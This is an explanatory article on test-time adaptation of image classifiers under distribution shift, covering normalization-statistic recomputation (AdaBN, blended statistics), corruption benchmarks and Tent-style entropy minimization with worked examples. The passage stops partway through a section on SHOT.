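# Test-time adaptation of classifiers by recomputing normalization statistics and minimizing prediction entropy

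## What test-time adaptation is, and the basic concepts

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model or its outputs after deployment, using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. Suppose a car uses a classifier to identify trucks, buses, cyclists and other objects in its camera images. Engineers trained the classifier on images from clear days, and the car now drives into fog. The fog lowers contrast and fades colors towards grey, and the classifier begins to make mistakes it did not make in clear weather. The car has the network's parameters and a steady stream of new images, but no labels for those images and no access to the training set.

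Test-time adaptation does without the training set for practical reasons. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the entropy-minimizing method of that name, lists bandwidth, privacy and profit, and adds that reprocessing the training data during use may take too much computation. The source model is the trained network before adaptation, the source data are its training data, and the target data are the inputs it receives in use.

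### Covariate shift and label shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x). Label shift changes the class frequencies, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y).

Fog causes covariate shift, not label shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses this example. Trucks are as common on the road as before, but pictures of them look different in fog, so p(x | y) changes. A foggy picture of a truck still shows a truck, so the correct rule for labeling images stays the same. But the source model learned an approximation to that rule from clear images, and its training never tested the approximation on foggy ones.

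Label shift is the opposite case. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, a 2019 paper on correcting for it, gives the example of a classifier that predicts an illness from symptoms and is then used during an outbreak. More people are sick, but sick people have the same symptoms as before. Suppose that 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. When 1% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having the disease. When 10% are sick, the chance is 47%. Because p(y | x) has changed, this is not covariate shift, and a model that still predicts 7% greatly underestimates the risk.

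Both definitions hold at once when the input fully determines the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. Many photographs nearly meet this condition, because a clear picture of a cyclist should be labelled "cyclist" however rare cyclists have become. If the car leaves the motorway for a shopping street and meets more cyclists and fewer trucks, the change may satisfy both definitions. In practice, adaptation researchers mostly use "covariate shift" when the images look different and "label shift" when the class proportions change.

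*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and found that most methods target covariate shift. That emphasis is a little odd for image recognition, because objects cause their images, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) associates label shift with problems in which the label causes the input. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that both shifts often occur together in real deployments.

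### Logits, softmax and prediction entropy

For each input, the last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for truck, bus and car are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

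Prediction entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms −p ln p are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. The nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. The maximum for C classes is ln C, which is 1.10 nats for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand.

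The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a car can compute entropy on the road. For the same reason, a confident wrong answer can have the same low entropy as a confident right one. If the object is a bus, the prediction above still has an entropy of 0.80. A model can also become much more confident without changing any of its answers. For example, doubling all three logits changes the probabilities to roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 and cuts the entropy to 0.35, but the answer is still "truck".

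### Normalization layers

A convolutional network passes an image through many layers, and each layer outputs a stack of maps, or channels. A channel holds the strength of one learned feature at every position in the image. A normalization layer rescales these values in two steps. First it centers and scales each value:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Then it applies a learned scale and shift, and outputs γx′ + β.

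The mean μ and variance σ² are the normalization statistics, which the layer computes from data. The network learns the affine parameters γ and β during training, one pair per channel. With μ = 3 and σ = 2, the first step turns an input of 5 into 1. With γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the second step turns that 1 into 2. Implementations also add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) included the second step in *Batch Normalization* so that normalizing would not restrict what the network can represent. If γ equals σ and β equals μ, the second step undoes the first and the layer returns its input unchanged.

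Types of normalization layer differ mainly in which values they use to compute μ and σ. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) wrote the common types as one formula, with a different set of values for each type. The table applies their definitions to a batch of 64 images in a layer with 256 channels of 56 × 56 positions.

| Layer type | Values that share one mean and variance | Number of values here |
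|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One channel, at all positions, in all images of the batch | 200,704 |
| Layer normalization | All channels, at all positions, in one image | 802,816 |
| Group normalization, 32 groups | Eight channels, at all positions, in one image | 25,088 |

Only batch normalization averages across images. During training, replacing one image in the batch changes μ and σ, and therefore the normalized values of the other 63. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a deployed network's output to depend only on its input, so they averaged the statistics over many training batches, stored the result and used those fixed numbers at inference. The stored statistics summarize how the network's channels behaved on the source data, and fog can make them outdated. Replacing them with the statistics of the incoming batch brings the dependence back, so the prediction for one foggy image varies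 with the other images in its batch. At the end of their paper, Ioffe and Szegedy wondered whether recomputing the means and variances might be enough to adapt a network to a new data distribution.

Layer and group normalization avoid this dependence on the batch because they compute their statistics from a single input. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) stresses that the layer does exactly the same computation in training and in use, and that it works with a batch of one. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this a key advantage over batch normalization. These layers also store no source statistics to replace, so only γ and β remain to adjust.

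### How the settings differ

Several older techniques also fit a model to new data. Wang and colleagues distinguish them by what data they need and when they optimize a loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss during training | Loss at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | Labeled | Supervised, on target data | None |
| Domain adaptation | Labeled | Unlabeled | Supervised on source data, plus a loss comparing source and target | None |
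| Test-time training | Labeled | Unlabeled | Supervised and self-supervised, both on source data | Self-supervised, on target data |
| Fully test-time adaptation | None | Unlabeled | No change to training | Unsupervised, on target data |

Domain adaptation would require the car's makers to have foggy images and the original training set together before deployment. Test-time training removes that requirement, but the network must be trained with an extra task beforehand. In the original version, which Niu and colleagues describe, the network has a shared encoder with two heads. One head learns the main task, and the other learns to predict which of four angles an image has been rotated by. The rotation task needs no human labels, so the system can keep training the encoder on it in the fog. This helps only if an encoder that gets better at judging rotations also gets better at recognizing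 trucks. Fully test-time adaptation works with any suitable model without special preparation, including one that somebody else trained, but its training signal must come from the model's own behavior on the target data.

The boundaries in the table are not strict. Some methods that adapt at test time also use statistics computed from source data before deployment. Terminology also varies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) counts adaptation to a complete, stored test set as test-time adaptation, while Xiao and Snoek treat it as a separate problem, source-free domain adaptation.

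Methods differ as well in when they update and how long they keep the result:

- In online adaptation, the model handles each batch once, in order of arrival, and predicts as it goes. Tent by default predicts first and updates afterwards, so what it learns from one batch affects only the next.
- In offline adaptation, the model updates on the whole test set, sometimes in several passes, and then predicts. A moving car cannot do this, but a hospital with an archive of scans from a new machine can.
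- In episodic adaptation, the system restores the source model after each input or batch. A bad update then does no lasting harm, but the model also forgets whatever it learned about the fog.

Niu and colleagues treat how much data each update uses and how long the update is kept as separate choices. Tent, for example, updates on each batch, and its user can either keep the changes or reset them. Researchers call adaptation continual when a system keeps its changes while conditions continue to shift, such as from fog to rain to night.

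In a 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues class test-time adaptation as one part of "test-time learning", in which a deployed system changes some stored state. They distinguish this from test-time scaling, in which a system uses more computation on each answer, usually without lasting change. They sort learning methods by the signal that drives the update, the part of the system that changes, the time horizon and the goal. They say that methods based on entropy and confidence suit cases where the covariate shift is modest and the source model's confidence is reasonably trustworthy. In another 2026 survey, Maharana and colleagues divide continual methods into three families, by whether the main idea is in the loss, a small set of adjusted parameters or added modules. In both schemes, some methods belong under more than one heading. For example, a method that recomputes normalization statistics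 and also minimizes entropy belongs under two.

### The corruption benchmarks

Most experiments on image classifiers use test sets introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This produces 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

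Every corrupted image keeps its original label, and every class keeps its original share of the images. In their standard form, the benchmarks therefore measure performance under covariate shift without label shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich built them to test networks that had never trained on these corruptions. An adaptive method updates on the corrupted images, though without labels, so its score measures something different from a frozen network's score.

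Their summary measure is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each type of corruption, one adds up the network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, multiplied by 100:

mCE = 100 × (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s,c) ]

AlexNet scores 100 by definition. If a network misclassifies 40% of foggy images, averaged over severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 50. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. An mCE of 50 therefore means that the network's error rate is half of AlexNet's, on average across corruptions, not that it misclassifies half the images.

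Many papers report the plain average error instead, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both figures. That paper also warns that research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. Published numbers may also differ because of the severity levels and the number of images used. Wang and colleagues average over all five severities on ImageNet-C but use only the highest on CIFAR-10-C. Maharana and colleagues note that the usual stream in continual experiments runs through the 15 corruptions one after another, with 10,000 images of each for CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 for ImageNet-C.

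## Recomputing normalization statistics on test data

BN adaptation replaces some or all of the contribution of the means and variances stored in a network's batch-normalization layers with statistics computed from the test data. It does not change the weights or the affine parameters γ and β, so it needs neither labels nor gradients. In the example of the car in fog, the system passes a batch of recent camera images through the network, and each batch-normalization layer uses that batch's statistics. Each later layer computes its statistics from inputs that earlier layers have already normalized with the new statistics.

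### Adaptive batch normalization

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed the method as adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. The survey *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) credits them with the first use of batch normalization for domain adaptation. They hypothesized that a network's weights store knowledge about labels, while its normalization statistics store the traits of the domain, meaning the kind of images it works on.

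An experiment to test this used a network trained on ImageNet and batches of 64 images. Each batch came from either the Caltech-256 photo collection or Bing image search, with the same classes in both. A linear classifier given only the means and variances of one layer, joined into a vector, could tell almost perfectly which source a batch came from. This supports half of the hypothesis, because it shows that the statistics carry information about the domain but not that the weights are free of it.

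AdaBN computes the statistics over all target images and then classifies each image with those fixed values, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other images share its batch. The size of the gain varied a lot:

- On Office-31, which has photographs of 31 kinds of object from three sources, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%.
- Between Caltech-256 and Bing, it rose from 49.9% to 51.7%. Nearly all of that came from adapting a Bing model to Caltech images.
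- In cloud detection, a network trained on images from one satellite had to find clouds in images from two others. The overlap between predicted and true cloud areas rose from 39% to 64.5% on one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other.

The satellite result is the most impressive, and in that case a new sensor altered every image in much the same way.

### The argument for corrupted images

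In 2020, several groups tried the method on corruption benchmarks. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues made the most detailed study, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). They argued that the usual score on ImageNet-C underestimates how robust a network can be in many applications. A car in a hailstorm, for example, receives many images of the same storm and can use earlier ones to adapt. Nado and colleagues also studied the method's effect on calibration.

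The argument has four premises:

- The corruption shows up inside the network mainly as changed channel means and variances.
- The later layers work properly only when their inputs are normalized as in training.
- The features that the network needs for recognizing objects survive the corruption.
- The images that supply the new statistics all share one shift.

If the premises hold exactly, the repair is exact too. Suppose that fog turns every value x in a channel into ax + b, with a positive. The channel's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation aσ. Normalizing with these new values gives

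(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

which is what the layer would have computed on a clear day. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, show that this works only for such linear distortions. If fog compresses large values more than small ones, matching the mean and variance leaves an error.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, offer some direct evidence for the premise about means and variances. In a randomly chosen layer, two clean batches of different pictures had very similar statistics. A clean batch and a noisy one differed more, even when they contained the same pictures. They concluded that the statistics mostly reflect the images' style rather than their content. Schneider and colleagues measured how far each corruption moves the statistics from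 their clean values. Within a family of corruptions, such as noise or blur, the network's error rose almost linearly with that distance.

### Blending source and test statistics

Statistics from a handful of images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones:

mean = N/(N+n) × source mean + n/(N+n) × test mean

variance = N/(N+n) × source variance + n/(N+n) × test variance

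Here n is the number of test images, and N is a pseudo-sample size that gives the source statistics the same weight as N test images. Setting N to 0 ignores the source statistics, and as N grows without limit, the adapted model approaches the source model.

If N = 16 and n = 8, the source statistics get a weight of 16/24, or two thirds. With a source mean of 0 and variance of 1, and a test mean of 2 and variance of 4, the blended mean is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 and the blended variance is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. An activation of 2, the average in the fog, is normalized to 2 with the source statistics, 0 with the test statistics and 0.94 with the blend, so the blend removes about half of the displacement.

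The choice of N trades one error against another. A large N keeps the statistics close to values that are wrong for fog. A small N relies on an estimate that depends on which few images happened to arrive. Schneider and colleagues put both errors on one scale with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. For two normal distributions, its square is

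W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

They treat a channel as a normal variable and each test image as one random draw from it. They then ask how far the blended statistics lie, on average, from the true target mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t. The exact average has no closed form because it contains the expected value of a square root, so they derive a lower and an upper bound. With μ_s and σ_s for the source, the lower bound is

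L = [σ_t − √(N/(N+n) σ_s² + (n−1)/(N+n) σ_t²)]² + N²/(N+n)² (μ_t − μ_s)² + n/(N+n)² σ_t²

The term with (μ_t − μ_s)² is the error from keeping the source mean, and it grows with N. The last term is the sampling noise in the test mean, and it shrinks as N grows. The term in square brackets measures the mismatch in standard deviation. The upper bound adds a correction for random variation in the estimated variance. Both bounds go to zero as the number of test images grows.

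In the example above, L is 5 with the source statistics alone, 2.25 at N = 16, 0.49 at N = 1 and 0.52 with the test statistics alone (N = 0). The shift is so large that the source statistics barely help. If fog instead moves the mean by only 0.5 and leaves the variance at 1, L is 0.25 with the source statistics alone, 0.13 with the test statistics alone and 0.085 at N = 4. If only the error in the mean counted, the best N would be σ_t² / (μ_t − μ_s)², so a smaller shift justifies a larger N.

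Schneider and colleagues say that their model ignores the special structure of deep networks, and they claim only a qualitative match. For example, the model does not account for a single image supplying thousands of correlated values per channel, one for each position. For practical use with fewer than 32 images, they suggest an N between 8 and 128.

### Results on the corruption benchmarks

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. Without adaptation, its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 76.7. Recomputing the statistics on all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity lowered the error to 62.2 and raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting with a single image and N = 16 lowered the error from 76.7 to 71.4.

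With no source statistics (N = 0), the network needed about eight images to perform as well as it did without adaptation, and the gains began to level off at 16 to 32. The table gives the mean corruption error for some other combinations.

| Test images (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
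| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With one test image and N = 1, the source and test statistics are weighted equally, and the network's score is worse than AlexNet's 100. With 128 or more images, the choice of N has little effect.

Schneider and colleagues then adapted 25 architectures from a public model library, with 2,000 images and N = 0. All improved, typically by about 10 points. The method also helped networks already trained to be more robust. Error fell from 65.3 to 51.0 for a network trained with AugMix, which uses mixtures of altered images, and from 53.6 to 45.4 for the best ResNet-50 of the time, which combined AugMix with another augmentation method. Benz and colleagues, using 32 images, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, they gained between 5 and 11 points with eight different networks.

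The method takes only a few lines of code, which switch the batch-normalization layers to training mode and leave the rest of the network unchanged. A system that can't hold a large batch can keep a running average of the statistics instead. Schneider and colleagues found that this came close to full adaptation even when images arrived one at a time. They also advise shuffling the test images so that the statistics reflect a mixture of classes. A moving car can't do this because it has to process images as they arrive, and batches with a skewed mix of classes are a serious problem for the method.

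In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a wide residual network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They used batches of 200 images, a common choice on this benchmark according to Maharana and colleagues. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on average, with gains of 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather, which includes the fog in the car example. The average gain was 3.5 points at the lowest severity and 23.1 at the highest.

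Adaptation lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions. All seven were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the source model already scored 90% or more. The losses were small, for example 0.8 points for the mildest change in brightness.

### Where the premises fail

ImageNet-C suits the method well because every batch contains one corruption at one severity. Schneider and colleagues also tried the method on other variants of ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The last two columns are for versions of the network that replace batch normalization with either group normalization or Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes normalization layers unnecessary.

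| Test set | Unadapted | Adapted | Group normalization | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet (new viewpoints and backgrounds) | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-C with all corruptions shuffled together | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |

Recomputing the statistics assumes that all the images in a batch share one shift. The shuffled test isolates this assumption because it keeps the same corruptions and changes only their order. The gain shrinks from more than 11 points to 0.2, because averaging over a batch that mixes fog, noise and blur gives statistics that don't describe any of them.

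*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) shows that mixed inputs can even turn correct answers into wrong ones. In its example, a classifier recognizes one class by a negative feature value. Half of that class lies around −9 and half around −1, so the mean is −5. We can think of the two halves as pictures of trucks at night and during the day. If three quarters of the trucks now appear at night, the mean falls to −7, although no individual picture looks different. Restoring the old mean adds 2 to every value. This moves the daytime trucks from −1 to +1, and the classifier gets most of them wrong.

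The same thing can happen within an image, because batch normalization also averages over positions. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the borders of test images, leaving the central quarter of the area intact. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 65.0%, and adaptation lowered it further, to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adaptation lowered accuracy on the blacked-out images from 22.6% to 11.8%. In the channels they inspected, the border's values were lower than normal in an early layer and higher than normal in a deeper one. Restoring the usual mean therefore distorted the scale of the values in the center, which had been closer to normal before adaptation.

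ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs on which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 does no better than chance. Recomputing the normalization statistics left the network's error above 99%. Schneider and colleagues concluded that the main problem on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet is the features the network has learned. New means and variances can't add a missing feature or correct a misleading one. Burns and Steinhardt similarly concluded that the method helps mainly when local image statistics change, as with noise or blur.

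The evidence is mixed for changes of artistic style. Results on ImageNet-R improved by almost 4 points, but *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (2021) reports that adapted networks did worse than the source model on VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, three benchmarks that test transfer between image collections. The paper argues that training tunes the weights to the source statistics, so replacing those statistics brings the two domains closer but disturbs the structure that separates the classes. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) found that new statistics moved the target features only part of the way to the source features on a shift from synthetic to real images.

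Recomputing normalization statistics may not help when the test data has no shift that it can correct. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set meant to repeat ImageNet's original collection process. ResNet-50 does much worse on it than on ImageNet, but Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation brought no improvement. Burns and Steinhardt found that adaptation lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 63.2% to 60.9%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, from 76.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet and from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

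Burns and Steinhardt traced these losses to data augmentation. Networks train on randomly cropped and flipped images, and the stored statistics describe those images. Test images are not altered this way, so their statistics differ even when nothing else has changed. When Burns and Steinhardt applied the training augmentation while estimating the new statistics, the losses disappeared. Augmentation may also explain some of the small losses on mild corruptions in the 2026 study, though Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test this.

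**Changed means and variances.** Recomputing normalization statistics assumes that the means and variances have changed on the test data, which may not hold for some networks trained on very large datasets. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, before and after adaptation, using a score where lower is better. The version trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7. A network of the same size that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, going from 51.7 to 51.6, and a still larger one got worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so much data removes most of the shift in means and variances, so adaptation has little to correct.

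Robustness alone doesn't explain this. A ResNeXt-101 trained with strong augmentation started at 44.5, slightly better than the largest Instagram model, and adaptation still improved it to 38.0. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) did not recompute the statistics for EfficientNet-L2, a network trained on 300 million images, because it relied on Schneider and colleagues' finding rather than a new test.

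Even when adaptation works, it may leave much of the shift uncorrected. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) compared the final features of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. After adaptation, their means and covariances pointed in roughly the same directions but could still differ greatly in scale.

### Networks without batch normalization

Many current image models, including vision transformers, use layer normalization, so BN adaptation does not apply to them. In 2020 that looked like a disadvantage. Schneider and colleagues measured a mean corruption error of 72.4 for a ResNet-50 with group normalization, compared with 76.7 for the batch-normalized network before adaptation and 62.2 after it. They supposed that corruption also shifts the internal values of group-normalized networks, but that the shift is harder to correct because no layer exposes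 it.

Mehrbod and colleagues correct part of the shift in each channel's values between training and test data by matching percentiles. Before deployment, they pass 10,000 training images through the network and store 101 percentiles of each channel's values, measured just after the normalization layer. At test time, they compute the same percentiles for the incoming batch and replace each value with the training value at the same percentile, interpolating linearly between neighboring percentiles. This can undo any distortion that preserves the order of the values, including nonlinear ones. The method requires access to training data before deployment.

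The table shows their average accuracy across ImageNet-C's usual 15 corruptions and its four extra ones, at the middle severity and with batches of 128 images.

| Network | Unadapted | BN adaptation | Percentile matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 41.6 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 55.7 | not applicable | 58.1 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger dataset | 60.0 | not applicable | 63.8 |
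| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 49.7 | not applicable | 52.7 |

In the batch-normalized network, recomputing the means and variances raises accuracy by 11.5 points, and matching the rest of the distribution adds only 1.3. That fits the premise that corruptions mostly change means and variances. The other three networks gain between 2 and 4 points. These averages include some losses. For example, the group-normalized ResNet-50 improved from 39.2% to 55.5% on zoom blur but fell from 54.5% to 50.9% on Gaussian noise.

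The unadapted group-normalized network also beats the adapted batch-normalized one here, 55.7% to 53.1%, reversing the order that Schneider and colleagues found. The studies used different trained networks, so the type of normalization layer may not be the cause. Still, this result means that using a better source model can help more than adapting an older one.

*Adapting Without Gradients* (Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different method, which keeps the network frozen and uses the mean and covariance of each test batch to shift stored class descriptions in the network's final feature space. On CIFAR-10-C, this raised accuracy from 72.0% to 85.7% for two batch-normalized networks, but only from 86.7% to 87.4% for four layer-normalized ones. On CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version, the gains were 15 and 3 points, respectively. The layer-normalized networks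 had less to gain because they made fewer errors before adaptation.

Some applied systems, including perception for self-driving cars, still use batch normalization. *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard test-time adaptation becomes unstable as these perception models grow, and often makes them worse. Its method adds learnable parameters to the batch-normalization layers to adjust the statistics to each input. On a driving dataset with corrupted sensor data, the new layers and a filter for unstable samples together improved detection by up to about 10%.

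## Minimizing prediction entropy over scale and shift parameters

BN adaptation replaces the normalization statistics but leaves the affine parameters γ and β at the values the network learned on clear images. Tent, short for "test entropy", also adjusts γ and β. In the car example, the system changes every γ and β slightly after each foggy batch, in the direction that makes its predictions more confident.

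### The algorithm

Tent needs a trained, differentiable network that outputs class probabilities. Wang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Discard the stored means and variances, and freeze every parameter except γ and β in the normalization layers.
2. Pass a batch of test images through the network, using the batch's own mean and variance in each layer.
3. Output the predictions.
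4. Compute L, the mean entropy of these predictions.
5. Compute the gradient of L for every γ and β, and take one step downhill.
6. Keep the new values and go on to the next batch.

With a learning rate η, the step is

γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ

β ← β − η ∂L/∂β

The Tent paper's diagram of this update has plus signs, which would raise the entropy if taken literally, but it is clear from the text that the method minimizes it.

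Because the network predicts before it updates, the first batch gets the same predictions as it would from BN adaptation with no source statistics. A user can repeat the forward pass after the update so that the current batch also benefits.

The affine parameters make up less than 1% of the network, but updating them takes much more computation than BN adaptation because the gradient has to pass back through the whole network to reach the γ and β of the first layers.

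All images in the batch share one scale γ and one shift β per channel in each normalization layer. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to one output value of a channel, and x′ the normalized value that output was computed from. Then ∂L/∂β is the sum of g over all positions and images, and ∂L/∂γ is the sum of g × x′, so each update is a compromise among the images. Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing because minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has the trivial solution of giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Sharing the parameters makes such solutions harder to reach, but the model can still collapse and assign almost every input to the same class.

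For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.00025 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For smaller datasets they used batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.001 and the Adam optimizer. They also shuffled the test images.

### The gradient of the entropy

The effect of an entropy step is easiest to see at the logits. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the derivation. Changing the logit z_j changes every class probability, because the probabilities must sum to one:

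∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i (1[i = j] − p_j)

Here 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of −p ln p is −(ln p + 1), so the chain rule gives

∂H/∂z_j = −Σ_i p_i (1[i = j] − p_j)(ln p_i + 1)

= −p_j (ln p_j + 1) + p_j Σ_i p_i (ln p_i + 1)

The last sum is 1 − H, which leaves

∂H/∂z_j = −p_j (ln p_j + H)

The earlier prediction of 0.7 for truck, 0.2 for bus and 0.1 for car has an entropy of 0.80. The gradient is −0.7 × (−0.36 + 0.80) = −0.31 for truck, +0.16 for bus and +0.15 for car. Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for truck and lowers the other two. If we could change the logits directly, a step of size 1 would turn the probabilities into about 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07 and cut the entropy to 0.65.

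In general, descent raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H), which is 0.45 in this example. The leading class always gains at least as much as any other, so a step on the logits alone can never change the predicted class. If the object is really a bus, the step only makes the wrong prediction more confident. Tent can change predictions because it updates γ and β, which affect all the logits of all the images.

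The gradient is zero when all classes are equally likely, because ln p_j = −H for every class. It is also zero when one class has probability 1, because ln p_j = 0 for that class, H = 0, and the other classes have probability 0. The table shows values between these two cases for three classes.

| Prediction | Entropy | Gradient for the top logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
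| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | −0.17 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, see the weak gradient near certainty as a flaw, because the most confident predictions are usually the most reliable to learn from. They rescaled the loss so that confident images keep more of their influence. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's average accuracy was 31.5% without adaptation, 40.0% with Tent and 43.7% with the rescaled loss. A vision transformer gained less over Tent, scoring 38.8% without adaptation, 53.1% with Tent and 54.0% with the rescaled loss.

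### Related methods

BN adaptation without source statistics is the same as Tent with a learning rate of zero. Other related methods use gradients, but with a different loss or in a different setting than Tent.

Hard pseudo-labeling treats the model's top class k as the correct label and minimizes −ln p_k. Its gradient for logit j is p_j − 1[j = k]. For the truck example this gives −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, which is close to the entropy gradient. The two methods differ more when the model is unsure. For the prediction (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the gradient for the top logit is −0.66 with a pseudo-label and −0.01 with entropy. Because near-random guesses have a large influence on hard pseudo-labeling, users commonly discard predictions below a confidence threshold.

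Soft pseudo-labeling uses class probabilities from a "teacher", usually an earlier copy of the model, as the target. If the teacher is identical to the current model and its probabilities are treated as constants, the gradient is zero, because the model already matches its target. Entropy minimization has a nonzero gradient only because the target changes with the prediction.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* compared these losses on the four ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning. A ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 69.5 without adaptation, 60.1 with soft pseudo-labels, 51.9 with hard pseudo-labels at the best threshold tested, and 50.0 with entropy minimization.

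Prediction entropy was used as a training loss long before Tent. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a mixture of labeled and unlabeled data. They maximized the log-likelihood of the labels minus λ times the entropy of the predictions on unlabeled examples. In experiments with two classes in 50 dimensions, logistic regression had an average error of 14.9% when it ignored the unlabeled examples, 14.1% with the entropy term and 10.4% when all the labels were known.

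They chose λ by cross-validation on the labeled data. In one experiment, they drew the class boundary through the middle of each cluster of points, so that cluster membership did not predict the labels. Cross-validation then set λ close to zero, and the error was about the same as without unlabeled data. Tent has no labels with which to constrain the model or detect that the entropy term is useless.

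**Information maximization.** Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, proposed a method called SHOT, which adds a diversity term to the entropy:

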